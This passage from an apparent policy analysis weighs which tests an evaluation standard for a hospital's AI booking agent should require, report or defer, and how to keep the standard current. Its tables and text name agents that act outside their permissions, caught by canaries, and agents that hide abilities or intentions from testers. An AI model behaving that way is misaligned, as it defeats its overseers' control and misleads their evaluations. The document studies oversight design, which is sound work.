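| 2. Share of bookings completed correctly | Low | Yes | Low | Required |
| 3. Check of shutdown and network limits before the test | High | Yes | Low | Required |
| 4. Control incidents and near misses during testing | High | No | Low | Report |
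| 5. Actions outside the agent's permissions, per 1,000 runs | High | Yes | High | Report |
| 6. Success rate of published attacks | High | Yes | High | Report |
| 7. Answers to secret questions on dangerous chemistry | High | Yes | High | Report |
| 8. Hiding abilities or intentions from testers | High | No | High | Defer |
| 9. Behaviour among other organisations' agents | High | No | High | Defer |
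| 10. Reassuring a frightened patient | Low | No | Low | Defer |

A wrong pass on item 3 adds little harm because testers would otherwise run the agent without any check. For item 4, the October 2026 practices from NIST, NSA and CISA define a near miss as an event that presented a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of a control incident, according to The National Law Review. Two laboratories could still disagree about whether an event qualifies, but nobody passes or fails by reporting one.

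Item 5 is easier to count. The same practices include placing "canaries" in the test environment to detect agents that exceed their limits, according to The Vanguard USA. Even if an agent stays within its permissions in 1,000 runs, its true failure rate could be as high as 0.3 percent, which at 500 bookings a day would mean one or two unauthorised actions daily.

For item 6, testers need common names for attacks. NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on agents on 9 November, with an index so that other documents can cite specific entries. Two laboratories could use it to show that they tried the same kinds of attack. A good score still wouldn't show that the agent can resist attacks invented later, so the hospital shouldn't treat it as permission to give the agent access to more records.

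The next table applies each of the other positions consistently. Bold marks a change from the committee's mixed approach.

| Item | Mixed approach | Narrow core | Reporting first | Processes first | Gravest risks first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Record | Required | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| 2. Bookings | Required | Required | **Report** | **Defer** | **Defer** |
| 3. Shutdown and network | Required | Required | **Report** | Required | Required |
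| 4. Incidents | Report | **Defer** | Report | **Required** | **Required** |
| 5. Permissions | Report | **Required** | Report | **Defer** | **Required** |
| 6. Attacks | Report | **Required** | Report | **Defer** | **Required** |
| 7. Chemistry | Report | **Required** | Report | **Defer** | **Required** |
| 8. Hiding | Defer | Defer | **Report** | Defer | **Required** |
| 9. Other agents | Defer | Defer | **Report** | Defer | **Required** |
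| 10. Reassurance | Defer | Defer | **Report** | Defer | Defer |

A committee that strictly waited for the science would defer all ten items and change seven decisions. The other four positions all require the record, because nobody can interpret the remaining results without it. All four also include the check on shutdown and network limits, at least as something to report.

The narrow core and the gravest-risks approach both require items 5 to 7, the first because laboratories can repeat the tests and the second because the harm could be severe. Neither gives much weight to the consequences of passing an agent that should have failed, so the mixed approach asks only for reports on these items. Supporters of the gravest-risks approach would reply that a company can file a report and then release the agent anyway. That objection is strong if nobody reads the reports, but much weaker if an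 insurer or regulator acts on them.

### Making sure the deferred work gets done

The committee should publish its list of exclusions, with a reason for each. Cohere did something similar in its safety framework, which leaves out radiological, nuclear and autonomy risks because it considers research on their likelihood immature. Most companies don't give a reason that readers can dispute. A list alone doesn't commit anyone to return to the excluded subjects, so for items 8 and 9 the committee should also name a group responsible for the work and a date for its first draft, as 3GPP did for much of what it left out of the first 5G release.

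The standard can also limit what a company may claim after passing. Anthropic's policy of May 2025 restricted its outside reviews to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a favourable review couldn't support a claim that its models were safe. The agent standard could let a company state the percentage of bookings that a named version of its agent completed correctly, but forbid it to call the agent "safe" or "secure" on that basis. The committee would need control over a certificate or trademark to enforce this, because a company can ignore a rule in a voluntary document.

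Expiry dates can apply to a standard's text or to the results of tests under it. IEEE's ten-year limit on the text puts pressure on committees, but the boundary-scan revision still wasn't finished on time. AIUC-1 limits the life of results by requiring new performance tests every quarter. The hospital's agent may change more often than that, so its results should also expire when somebody replaces the model or gives it new tools.

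Finally, a change in capability or an incident can trigger a review. The Korean company Naver commits to evaluating its models every three months or when performance rises sixfold. If performance were measured by the length of tasks a model can complete, and that length doubled every four months, a sixfold rise would take about ten months. The three-month rule would therefore normally come first and cover gradual change, and the sixfold rule would matter only after a sudden jump.

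Naver's rule triggers a new test, though, not a new edition of a standard. Paskov and colleagues proposed alerts that would prompt updates to standards, but no AI evaluation standard seems to have adopted such a trigger. The agent committee could agree to reopen its standard if an agent that did well under it later causes a serious control incident. But the committee would need to hear about the incident, and developers report such incidents to NIST and the NSA only voluntarily. The trigger might never go off, so the committee should also set a fixed review date.
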